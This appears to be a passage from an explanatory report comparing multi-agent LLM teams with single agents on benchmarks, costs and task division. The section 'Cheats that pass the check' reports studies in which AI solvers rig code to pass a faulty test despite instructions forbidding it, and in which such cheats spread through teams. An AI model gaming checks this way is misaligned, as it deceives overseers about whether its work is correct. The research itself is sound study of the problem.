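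Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives solvers weaker feedback. Its scripts mark a task only after the solvers stop, and the checks available during the work can be incomplete. In one task that asked for the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix, solvers could check that their answer was an eigenvalue but not that it was the dominant one. A single Sonnet 4.6 solver completed 52.5% of the 89 tasks. The best of two separate solvers completed 62.4% and a team of two completed 60.7%, a difference of one or two tasks.

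The result fits the explanation, but it could also have another cause. Each team submitted one shared result, while two separate solvers submitted two and got credit if either passed. Because the team had only one chance to pass, the experiment can't show whether better feedback would have put it ahead.

### A wider test, and several small teams

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran the same kind of comparison on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors, writing formal proofs and finding a source of groundwater pollution. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, and solvers usually had 12 hours. Team members could read and post to a shared forum whenever they chose.

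The table shows five of the tasks. Higher scores are better on all five, but the scales differ, and the groundwater score can exceed 100.

| Task | Best of 10 solvers | One team of 10 | Best of 100 solvers | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Groundwater source | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
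| Balancing load across processors | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Fast decoding on a graphics processor | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

A team of ten communicating solvers beat the best of ten separate solvers on eight of the twelve tasks. The decoding task, one of the four exceptions, is consistent with the accumulation account, in which teams gain by building on shared progress. Almost every attempt at this task scored zero, so solvers had little progress to share.

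Two of the 12 tasks gave no official score until the end, although solvers could run their own checks. A team of ten lost on the load-balancing task and narrowly won on the other. Two results are too few to show whether the official score matters.

Several small teams worked better than either extreme. The expected best of *N* independent results is roughly

μ + σ*a*(*N*),

where μ is the average result, σ is the standard deviation and *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. On the graph task, a lone solver averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Since *a*(100) is about 2.51, the formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100, very close to the measured 81.5. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and *a*(10) is about 1.54, so the prediction for the best of ten teams is 92.1. The measured value was 95.1.

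The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate solvers on 10 of the 12 tasks. A single team of 100 gets only one try, so its result depends on how well such teams do on average, and its members can all settle on the same approach. Wang and colleagues tested teams of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100. However, they ran only one or two teams of 100 per task, and the forum for a team that large listed only the newest and unread posts.

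The comparison matched teams and independent solvers on the number of solvers and hours, but not on tokens. Team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as independent solvers, depending on the task. The extra tokens probably don't account for the teams' lead, because independent solvers gained little from extra attempts. Their first 50 attempts brought at least 81% of the improvement that came with 100.

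The benefit of communicating also depended on time and the model's ability. On the graph task, pairs that had communicated for six hours averaged 57.4, about the same as the 57.6 for the better of two separate solvers. When the researchers repeated the comparison on eight tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led throughout on three, tied on three, and trailed on two for at least part of the range. A team can add little to a task that a model does well alone, so the best models of late 2026 would probably benefit from teams on problems that are still hard for them.

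The earlier study by Qu and colleagues gives more direct evidence of accumulation. Four copies of Opus 4.6 with a shared memory beat the best of four separate runs on all three tasks tested. In one task, speeding up a small program for a simulated processor, 36% of attempts started from another copy's code. Those attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and they accounted for two thirds of the new records. Part of the difference could be because solvers chose the most promising code to build on.

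### When discoveries don't build on each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test on a task where progress accumulates much less. Forty-five solvers searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate model decided which were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent solvers found 21 using 6.5 million.

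The team used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the separate solvers used about 310,000. But Anthropic had assigned the separate solvers to each project's core code, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the team found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability. Much of the team's apparent efficiency therefore came from choosing where to look, which a solver could also do alone.

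The accumulation account predicts a small gain here, because finding one vulnerability usually does little to help find the next. The team did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of bug, so it may have had some advantage that the token counts don't show. Both methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so running both found more than either did alone.

Other experiments in the same report show why the rule about different starts matters. In one, 18 of 30 solvers that started together on a game gave their code branch the same name. In another, more than half of the solvers asked to make something impressive built one of two kinds of program, even though they could have talked to each other first.

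### Cheats that pass the check

Solvers that adopt whatever scores best will also adopt a cheat if the check accepts it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave solvers programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade workarounds, such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and told solvers to report any task they could not complete.

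Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. The team instructions added that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests, and 33% of solvers in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any peer's work. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the shared record, 94% of the solvers that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

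Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the solvers that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A solver can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 solvers in which each could see the work of six neighbours. When one cheater was planted, the share of solvers that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When honest solvers posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12%. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 20% still cheated after the same kind of warning if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

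These rates don't predict how often ordinary teams cheat, because solvers had to break the rules to pass every visible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

That result may not hold for other models from the same company. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models ten programs written by a peer that had learned to cheat during training. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Across the full set of tasks, cheats tended to disappear as programs passed between solvers, because honest solutions diluted them. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheats could persist after the original cheater had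 left. Teams also have the most to gain from sharing on these hard tasks.

The problem also arises in real searches for better programs. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that exploited known flaws in the scoring of two graphics-processor tasks. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Park and colleagues hid their packing and compression test data from the solvers, but solvers could still submit repeatedly and learn their scores. The winning MNIST program classified 9,941 of 10,000 test images correctly, one more than the 99.4% target required, so it might fall just short of the target on new images.

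## Does dividing the task work better than having every agent solve it?

Dividing a task among agents saves time when its parts don't depend on one another. It improves accuracy less often, and it hurts performance when each step needs the result of the one before. In hard reasoning problems, most of the work that could run in parallel is alternative attempts at the same problem rather than separate parts of it, so dividing the task helps less than it does in software or financial research.

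### Parts and attempts

Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, illustrate division with a problem that asks for the sum of all real roots of

(2ˣ − 4)³ + (4ˣ − 2)³ = (4ˣ + 2ˣ − 6)³.

The two brackets on the left add up to the bracket on the right, so the equation has the form *a*³ + *b*³ = (*a* + *b*)³. That holds only if *a*, *b* or *a* + *b* is zero. The three cases give *x* = 2, *x* = ½ and *x* = 1, which sum to 3.5. Three workers can each take one case, but none can start until someone has spotted the pattern, and no one can compute the final sum until all three have finished.

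Suppose spotting the pattern takes 200 tokens, each case takes 400 and the sum takes 100. One agent writes 1,500 tokens in a row. With three workers, the longest path from start to finish is 700 tokens, so the answer arrives 2.1 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and *n* agents split it evenly, the speed-up is at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example *p* is 0.8, so five agents could work at most 2.8 times as fast as one. Even with more agents, the speedup could not exceed 5 times, because the other fifth of the work takes as long as before. Five agents would not reach 2.8 on this problem because it has only three cases, which leaves two agents idle.

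Three solvers could instead each attempt the whole problem, writing 4,500 tokens in total and taking as long as one solver. Suppose an agent gets each case right 90% of the time. The answer needs all three cases, so it is right 73% of the time, whether one agent solves them all or three workers take one each. Dividing the work therefore makes the answer faster but no more reliable. A majority vote among three full attempts would be right about 82% of the time if their errors were independent.

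### Coding teams against the bound

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five copies of one model. Each job had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on others. They set *p*, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2, which limits five agents to 3.6, 1.7 or 1.2 times the speed of one. These figures come from the March preprint; the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in November.

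When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speed-ups followed the predicted order, and the most sequential jobs gained almost nothing. On the most parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the bound, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer.

Teams did much worse when the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 without, so the typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had finished, and started on functions before the code they relied on existed. The median number of failed tests during the work rose from 4 to 19. Self-organising teams lost less time to slow members, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished work, but this saved only about a second per round.

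Even with assigned work, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on the most sequential jobs and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Discussing a separate study of paired coding agents in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### Which tasks gain from coordination

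A team might find things that one agent would miss, as well as work faster. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the success rates of a single agent and four team designs, using nine models and six benchmarks. In the centralised design, a lead agent splits the task among workers and assembles their results. In the decentralised design, the agents debate as peers. The hybrid design combines these two. In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

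The table gives average success on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

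Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to the structure of the tasks. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and crafts the item. A lead agent split this among three workers. One researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did any necessary work. A question about a company merger divides more naturally. One worker can read the news, another can read the regulatory filings, and a third can study the effect on operations.

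Division explains less of the finance result than this account suggests. The independent design, in which agents don't communicate, scored about 55%, a 57% relative improvement over the single agent. Roughly 20 of the 28 points that the lead agent's team gained were therefore possible without a lead agent. The independent design joins several reports, which may cover more of what the graders look for. The same approach scored only 17.0% on PlanCraft, where extra material doesn't help. The independent design is also a poor stand-in for self-consistency or best@*k* because it has neither a vote nor a verifier.

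It is unclear how well the study matched budgets. Kim and colleagues report that every design used the same average number of reasoning tokens. They also report that one agent had about three times as much success per token as the centralised team, although the two succeeded almost equally often overall. These figures cannot both be right if they count the same tokens. If the teams used more tokens than the single agent, the comparison favours the single agent even more.

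### The strength of the single agent

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

The threshold comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

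0.040 − 0.236*z*,

where *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, or about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone would let the threshold fall anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

In one check, the rule still matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the averages include exceptions. On WorkBench, debating peers did better than a single agent that was well above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34.4%, which is below the threshold, but a lead agent with workers scored only 27.8%.

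With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the agent's strength from the effect of the kind of task. On PlanCraft, the single agent is strong and the steps must be done in order, so either could explain why teams did worse. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the 45% threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models pass 45% on many more tasks, so under this rule teams would be used only for harder ones.

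### How much of hard reasoning divides into parts

The earlier figure for DeepSeek-V4, whose parallel steps were mostly alternative attempts, comes from a comparison of nine models by Zhang and colleagues. They used a language model to sort parallel steps into subtasks and "trials", meaning alternative attempts. The comparison used the first 100 problems of Humanity's Last Exam and the first 100 of OpenMathReasoning, a collection of mathematics problems.

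On Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up more than half of these steps for every model, from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. Every model's share was lower on the mathematics problems, where it ranged from 37.1% to 68.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trials matter more as problems get harder. The figures for commercial models are less certain because their developers hide the full reasoning, so the researchers had to sort the steps in summaries instead. The percentages also leave out steps that cannot run in parallel, so they don't give the *p* in the speed-up formula.

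Models can learn to divide their reasoning, which mainly saves time. Mahankali and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to assign subtasks to three workers and then read their reasoning. It was about as accurate as the original model, but its longest path was 35% to 40% shorter. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to mark subtasks and trials so that a program could run them in parallel. This cut the average time on the six hardest problems of AIME 2024 from 716 seconds to 487.

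A shorter path can raise accuracy when time is limited. With at most 2,048 tokens on the longest path, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 34.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for a version without it. With at most 24,576 tokens, the scores were 75.7% and 70.2%. Some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than from better division of the task.

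Despite these speed-ups, dividing a task does not replace making more attempts at it. In the earlier multi-hop comparison, parallel subtasks did worse than a single chain of thought once the budget reached 1,000 tokens. Division can also be combined with repeated attempts. On AIME 2024, Mahankali and colleagues found that voting over three runs of their divided model was faster and more accurate than voting over three runs of the original.

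### A team or more reasoning effort

Software projects are easier to divide than mathematics problems. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares paying for a team of agents with paying for more reasoning by one agent, using 50 web applications that agents had to build from written specifications. In a team, a lead agent could assign parts of the application to as many as five subagents at once. The score is the average share of interface tests that an application passed.

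| Model and reasoning effort | Design | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 minutes |
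| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 minutes |

Switching to a team multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 5.1, depending on the model and its effort setting. Of the four differences in score, only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4 points). The interval for Opus at maximum effort runs from −1.4 to 8.3 points, so a useful gain is still possible there, but it would be expensive at $122 per application.

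For Sol, raising a single agent's effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points for $3.60, while switching to a medium-effort team added 7.3 points for $1.85. Each point cost about 32 cents with more effort and 25 cents with the team, so neither is clearly better value. The team is much faster but scores lower than the single agent at maximum effort. Another option is to change the model, since one Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than every Sol set-up and cost less than either Sol set-up at maximum effort.

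Most of the extra cost came from rereading context, because each subagent keeps its own context and the program sends it again with every call to the model. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. Sol's lead agent handed out the parts within the first few minutes, whereas Opus's usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive groups. Much of the work in Opus's teams therefore stayed sequential, and they took longer than one agent.

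Vals AI ran each set-up once and did not compare the teams with repeated, independent attempts at the full task by a single agent. For the price of Sol's medium-effort team, a developer could run the single agent two and a half times and keep the application that passed the most tests. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 7.3-point gain came from dividing the work and how much from spending more.

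### Solvers that all attempt the same problem

The speed-up bound does not apply to solvers that each attempt the whole problem, because it assumes that every step takes a fixed amount of work, while the time needed to discover something varies by chance. In the earlier example, ten improvements had to come one after another, so *p* is zero and the bound allows no speed-up. Yet five solvers that shared each improvement finished in two hours on average instead of ten, because the team could move on as soon as one of them succeeded. This is how the communicating teams without roles could do well on puzzle games that must be played in sequence. PlanCraft tasks like the wall take only a few obvious steps, so there is little to discover.

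Some costs of dividing a task also apply when communicating solvers each attempt the whole task. They have to read messages and sometimes wait for one another, and they add little when one solver nearly always succeeds. Conflicts over files are easier to avoid, since each solver can keep its own copy of the work.

A team can also divide roles without dividing the problem. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tried this on 23 very hard problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. With GPT-6.1 Sol, independent agents solved 8 problems (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A system that first explored different approaches and then had a team check each promising answer solved 18 (78%). The margins are only five problems each, but the results are consistent with the evidence on debate, where solvers tended to settle on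 one answer too early. Here the gain came from assigning some agents to explore other approaches and others to check answers.
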